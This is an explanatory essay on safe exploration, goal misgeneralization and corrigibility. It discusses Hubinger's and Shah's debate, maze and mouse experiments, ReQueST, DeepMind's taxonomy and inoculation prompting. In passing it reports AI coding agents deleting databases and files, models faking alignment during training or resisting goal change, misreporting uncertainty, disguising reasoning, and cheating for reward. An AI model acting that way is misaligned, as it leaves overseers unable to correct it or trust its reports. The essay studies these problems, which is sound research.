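A more intelligent agent does no better here, because it has no evidence to reason from. Prior knowledge would help. If the agent has good reason to think the good world is 90% likely, pressing is worth 0.9 points per step on average and is clearly the better choice, although it is still a mistake one time in ten. Wendl and colleagues give their agent this kind of knowledge before it starts, in the form of a cautious policy. A single answer from someone who knows what the button does would also settle the question.

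The same uncertainty explains why the agents studied by Cohen and colleagues must keep trying everything, and so end up destroyed or incapacitated. Suppose such an agent gave up on an action after a thousand attempts. In one possible world, the next attempt would have brought maximal reward forever, and an agent guaranteed to be eventually optimal can't ignore that world. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

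Cohen and his co-authors contrast this with a Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs each experiment by how likely it is to lead to more reward. In their example, one action always earns half a point. Another either earns nothing until some unknown step and a full point from then on, or never earns anything. The uncertain action is worth trying at the start. If it still earns nothing at step 100, the probability that it ever will has fallen to about 1%, and the agent does better to stop trying it. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and was right not to test it.

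This example supports Hubinger's argument, because knowing when an experiment isn't worth the risk is part of being competent. But the Bayes-optimal agent's safety depends on the beliefs it starts with, and if it starts out too confident that the button is safe, it will press it.

Plaut has mainly studied agents that can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) designed an agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does. They left open whether an agent with only one attempt, in an environment with irreversible actions, could also earn high reward while asking for help less and less often. The later proof by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between similar situations, such as a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. Without this assumption, they point out, avoiding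 catastrophe is impossible in their model, even with a mentor.

These results show that a better learning algorithm alone would not keep an agent out of traps. They do not show that traps are an alignment problem, because the agent at the button has exactly the objective its designers intended. They also do not show that a more capable system would fall into traps as often. Prior knowledge is a large part of what people mean by capability, and a language model trained on accounts of deleted databases does not need to delete one to learn what happens. The results therefore don't refute Hubinger's classification. The classification does not imply that developers can leave the problem to general progress, and Hubinger doesn't claim that it does. He writes that calling it a capability problem does not make current safe exploration research any less useful.

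An agent also has to act on what it knows. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, includes a project on language-model agents in risky situations. By default, these agents tended to act even where there was danger. When researchers told the agents in the prompt that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out negative consequences, safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The instruction gave the models no information about the dangers, so some of their unsafe behaviour came from a lack of caution rather than a lack of ability. Plaut also concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help.

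### Mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind report (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), later drew a distinction similar to Hubinger's. It divides the risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last of which arise from interactions among many people or systems. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It makes a mistake if it causes harm without knowing that its actions would have consequences the developer didn't intend. The report's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it.

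By this test, Claude Opus 5's deletion was a mistake, and whether the Replit deletion was one again depends on what the agent knew. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a clearer mistake. Junctions are folders that point to other folders, and an agent that handled them correctly would have left those files alone.

Shah and his co-authors list four remedies for mistakes, and the first is to improve AI capabilities, as Hubinger's argument would suggest. The other three, which don't require a better model, are to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, to use shields that verify actions, and to deploy systems in stages. Antipov likewise treats the Claude incident as a lesson in the danger of giving an agent unlimited permissions. Shah and his co-authors otherwise leave mistakes aside, because their DeepMind report is about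 harm on a scale that affects humanity. They argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically.

The two classifications differ when a model has the wrong goal. Suppose the robot whose goal is an empty floor throws away a visitor's bag without knowing that anyone wants it. DeepMind's scheme classifies this as a mistake, because the robot did not know that its developer would object. Judged by the robot's own goal, it is not an accident, because the floor is now emptier. If the robot later becomes more capable and learns that people want their bags back, it will stop if it cares about what they want. If it cares only about the floor, it will continue, and the same act will then count as misalignment.

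## Hubinger's argument that exploration is also an alignment problem

A robot whose goal is an empty floor can explore a whole office without learning that its goal is wrong. Hubinger described this difficulty in "Safe Exploration and Corrigibility" (2019), which he soon tried to clarify in a second essay. The second essay treats avoiding mistakes as a capability problem, while the first describes a problem that greater capability does not solve and may make worse.

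### Random and learned exploration

The essay starts with epsilon-greedy choice, in which a fixed rule adds random moves to a policy. Engineers can separately check how the policy behaves without the random moves and how much damage random moves would do in that environment. Hubinger argues that if the policy is safe by itself and the environment is safe on average, then the exploration is safe on average too. Shah pointed out that such an agent can still fall into traps. Hubinger agreed, since his claim covers only safe environments.

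With many newer algorithms, including PPO, the policy itself learns to explore. Designers encourage this by adding a term to the training objective, usually one that rewards unpredictable choices of action. Another method, random network distillation, gives the agent a bonus in states where it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states and improve as it returns to them, so the bonus draws it towards new states. This method set a record on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires a lot of exploration.

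In these systems, one network chooses both the moves that earn reward and the moves that explore. Engineers cannot switch off exploration and test the rest, so the two-part safety check no longer works.

Hubinger thinks learned exploration performs better because exploring is only a means to an end. How much an agent should explore depends on how useful the information is for its task, and random moves are made regardless of that. Ideally, an agent would explore exactly as much as its goal requires. But such an agent judges information by the goal it already has, even if that goal is wrong.

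### The arrow and the end of the maze

Hubinger's example comes from an experiment he had proposed earlier. Developers reward a model for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. They then put the model in a larger maze and move the arrow somewhere else. The model may get lost, which would show only that it cannot solve large mazes. It may go to the end, as the developers intended. Or it may navigate skilfully to the arrow, which would show that its capabilities have carried over to the new maze but the intended objective has not.

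One reader of the proposal could not tell from the large maze whether the intended goal was the arrow or the end. The small mazes do not resolve this, because the arrow and the end were in the same place in all of them.

Suppose the model has learned to seek the arrow and now explores the large maze. It tries corridors, learns which are dead ends and gets better at finding arrows. Going to the end of the maze as well would help show whether the developers intended the arrow or the end as the goal, but it would bring the model no closer to an arrow, so the model never compares the two.

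Hubinger distinguishes capability exploration, which helps a model pursue its current goal, from objective exploration, which produces evidence for correcting that goal. He argues that a model with a goal of its own will by default do only capability exploration, so exploring makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. More exploration of the small mazes would not have helped, because the evidence needed to correct the goal exists only in mazes where the arrow and the end are in different places.

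### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In one, based on an idea of Hubinger's, they trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that they always placed in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

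In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how rare the revealing mazes can be before a mouse learns the wrong goal. They trained the mouse in randomly generated mazes, usually with the cheese in the top left corner. They varied the share of training mazes with cheese elsewhere, mostly between 0.001% and 10%, and tested the mouse on 256 mazes of that type. Under ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek the corner unless the share was at least about 10%.

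If 1% of the mazes have cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible policy may not remove such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek and his co-authors address this by choosing training mazes according to regret, the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible score. A second program looks for the mazes with the highest regret and trains the mouse on those more often. A mouse that seeks the corner does worst where the cheese is elsewhere, so it meets more and more of these mazes until it learns to seek the cheese. Every version they tested taught the mouse the right goal when 1% of the original mazes had cheese outside the corner, and some also worked with a smaller share.

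They also proved that a nearly perfect version of the method would keep the mouse's score close to the best possible in any mixture of mazes. The existing versions failed when the revealing mazes were too rare for the program to find. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret inaccurately.

This amounts to objective exploration by the training process rather than the mouse. It also depends on the reward being correct in the unusual mazes. The experimenters' reward was correct there because they rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it was. Designers who had never imagined cheese outside the corner might have rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner.

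Correcting a goal late in training may also leave traces of the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They then trained 96 of them on a second object and tested all 108 on pairs of objects. The agents often still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them.

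These experiments infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Hubinger thought a model would have to search internally to fail in this way. Shah disagreed, because learned rules of thumb that involve no search can also work well in new places and lead to the wrong goal.

### Three kinds of corrigibility

Since a model has no reason of its own to check its goal, Hubinger turns to corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or to help them do so. He divides it into three kinds, each building on the one before.

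A model has indifference corrigibility if it has no preference about whether people change its goal. Such a model, if it sought arrows, would let its developers retrain it to seek the end of the maze. Until then, it would keep collecting arrows and do nothing to show them that anything was wrong.

Exploration corrigibility combines indifference with objective exploration. The model actively looks for information that helps people correct its goal. In the large maze, it might visit both the arrow and the end, or tell its developers that the two are now in different places.

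Cooperation corrigibility adds what Hubinger calls corrigible alignment, meaning that the model's goal is a pointer to what people want. In the maze, the model's goal is to do whatever its developers want, rather than to "reach the arrow". It is uncertain what they want, and acts on its best estimate while it learns more.

Hubinger suggested that the first two kinds together could help prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. A model that is indifferent to losing its goal has no reason to protect it, and one that also looks for errors in its goal may expose them early. He thought developers could plausibly manage without cooperation corrigibility, but he did not commit to that view.

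Hubinger's scheme does not explain how to produce even indifference, the simplest kind of corrigibility. He guessed that it would come from myopia, meaning that a model optimizes only for the near-term results of its actions, and he left the details for later. Shah thought that cooperation corrigibility sounded like existing work on assistance games, in which a machine acts to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance. Hubinger agreed that the two were similar, but said he wanted to classify the kinds of corrigibility, not recommend that approach.

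### Who decides what to explore

Shah mainly objected that the essay confused exploration within an episode with exploration across episodes. He argued that across episodes, an algorithm written by people determines what to try. He counted random network distillation and bonuses for unpredictability among these algorithms, although Hubinger had called such exploration learned. A policy cannot affect this process, so whether the policy has its own goal makes no difference there.

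Hubinger accepted the distinction and said he had been thinking mostly of online learning. But he added that a model with a fixed goal should have an incentive to get better at pursuing that goal through training, but not to let training replace it, so some exploration across episodes should arise without encouragement. Shah disagreed, because deep reinforcement learning optimises a policy's behaviour within an episode, and asked for a concrete environment and algorithm.

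In his later essay, Hubinger kept the claim only for a model that is aware of its own training. Such a model might also limit its exploration so that training does not change it.

Shah had the stronger argument for the algorithms of the time, and designers can use their control over training to add objective exploration, as Abdel Sadek and his co-authors later did. But the maze example still holds, because it concerns a trained model exploring within a single maze.

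Hubinger's argument would matter more if training no longer came in episodes, as Alex Ray, a co-creator of Safety Gym, expected. Ray was content to call all the resulting exploration "safe exploration". Hubinger worried that a model with a goal would then explore in service of that goal by default, so developers would need something like corrigibility to get evidence about whether the goal was right.

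### Uncertainty about the goal

Shah also argued that objective exploration needs no special theory, because an agent uncertain about its objective will look for information about it, just as an agent uncertain about a maze will look for a map.

Suppose the model gets 100 points for reaching whichever place its developers intended and nothing for reaching the other, and loses 5 points if it asks them. If it thinks the arrow is 60% likely to be right, going straight there earns 60 points on average, while asking first guarantees 95, so it will ask. If it is 99% sure of the arrow, going straight there earns 99 on average, so it will not. It will ask only when it is less than 95% sure.

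This supports Shah's point but also shows that it depends on the agent starting with the right uncertainty. The small mazes give no grounds for being 99% sure that the goal is the arrow, but they also contain nothing that would correct a model that was. Hubinger replied that nobody knew how to build an agent with the right uncertainty, how to verify that it had it, or which possible goals it should consider and what probability it should give each. Shah had already conceded that an agent can't properly explore objectives without a well-specified set of possibilities. He noted that the same is true of exploring an environment, as the button in the "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates.

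### Asking people about hypothetical behaviour

Another commenter thought that a working method already explored objectives. Hubinger had mentioned the method himself, as a way of restraining capability exploration. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call it ReQueST. It lets a system learn what people consider dangerous before it acts in the real environment, in four steps:

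1. Train a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, using recorded behaviour.
2. Use it to invent sequences of behaviour, and ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and repeat the questions until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. Deploy an agent that plans its actions using both the environment model and the predicted rewards.

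The system invents four types of behaviour. The first has high predicted reward, so that the person can catch cases where the prediction is wrong. The second has low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the third is unlike anything the person has labelled. The fourth, which the commenter was referring to, makes the networks disagree as much as possible. If some networks predict reward at the arrow and others at the end, it is most useful to ask the person about a case where the arrow and the end are in different places. The answer is evidence about which goal people intended, so the commenter was right to call this objective exploration.

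Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent trained near its goal and far from a trap, then started the test near the trap. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time, because they had rarely encountered the trap. The experimenters designed the task so that only questions about places the agent did not normally reach would reveal the danger, which gave their method a large advantage. Leike and Reddy (2019) also acknowledge in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that an accurate model of a visually complex environment can be hard to obtain.

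Reddy and colleagues' first step can be dangerous too, because it trains the environment model on random movements. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with 160 hours of careful exploration by paid workers, who controlled a character in a simulated arena. Another 10 hours of human feedback taught the system to collect apples without falling off the edge. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the workers' own. The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average.

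The method's search for disagreement is limited for Hubinger's problem because it finds an ambiguity only if the networks have learned different answers. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents learned the same wrong goal in repeated training runs with different random starting points. If reward predictors behave similarly, all of them might pick the arrow, and the system would find no disagreement to ask about. Its search for unfamiliar behaviour might still find a maze with the arrow moved, but only by chance.

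### One name for two problems

Shah thought that avoiding accidents and getting the right goal were almost unrelated and should not both be called safe exploration. Hubinger replied that he had no strong feelings about the name and only wanted to show that there were further problems in how models explore.

The two problems do call for different remedies. An agent that puts a mop in an outlet has explored too boldly, whereas the arrow-seeking model has explored too little for its designers to learn what its goal is. The remedies can also conflict, because restricting an agent to familiar situations prevents accidents but may also keep it away from situations that would reveal a wrong goal. ReQueST avoids some of this conflict because a person can judge a dangerous situation that the agent has only simulated.

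### Motivations in language models

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) apply a related distinction to language models in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. They argue that during reinforcement learning a model explores both what it does (actions) and why it does it and how it sees itself while doing it (motivations). They use "motivations" to mean general features inside the model that belong more to the character it is playing than to the situation, and that influence how it behaves in other situations. The term doesn't refer to feelings.

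When reward is based on results, a model that is kind and a model that pretends to be kind earn the same reward as long as they behave identically. The small maze has the same ambiguity between pursuing the arrow and pursuing the end. Hubinger wanted exploration to provide evidence about the goal. Riché and colleagues propose that developers also control which motivation is present when a model earns its reward, so that training strengthens a good one.

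They expect changing the model's motivation to meet less resistance than restricting its actions. If developers block a high-reward action, training pushes the model to get around the restriction, possibly by deception. If they change only the motivation, the model can still earn the full reward. They also doubt that ordinary capability research will solve the problem, because a developer who wants high scores has little reason to care why the model achieves them.

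One of their proposed techniques is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, and remove the instruction when they test the model. The model shows the trait much less than one trained without the instruction. One explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely during training, so training does less to make it part of the model's general character.

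Riché and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which using similar prompts during reinforcement learning changed how a model behaved in other situations but not in training. Other studies they cite found that training on correct answers can still encourage cheating if the accompanying reasoning includes ideas about how to cheat. Models trained to write insecure code often behave badly in unrelated conversations too, but this largely disappears if the training examples present the code as educational.

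Riché and colleagues call this evidence suggestive but not decisive, because none of it separates the effects of motivations from those of actions. Two of them had recently examined seven experimental set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) and found that researchers can misread such results. A model may show less of a trait in testing because the prompt has changed, rather than because it has learned a different character. Anthropic also reported that inoculation prompting sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that developers have to know beforehand which behaviour they want to prevent.

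One commenter objected that developers could reward good reasoning as well as results. Another replied that a model might then learn to disguise its reasoning, and preferred to fix tasks that allow cheating and restart training from an earlier point. A third doubted that characters would survive very heavy reinforcement learning. This commenter suggested that a network trained from scratch by reward alone would probably not develop anything like a character, so enough of the same training might erode an existing one.

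Riché and colleagues themselves raise a similar doubt. A model might learn to describe its motives as good while something else drives its behaviour, much as people rationalise what they do. Developers would then have changed only what the model reports about itself.
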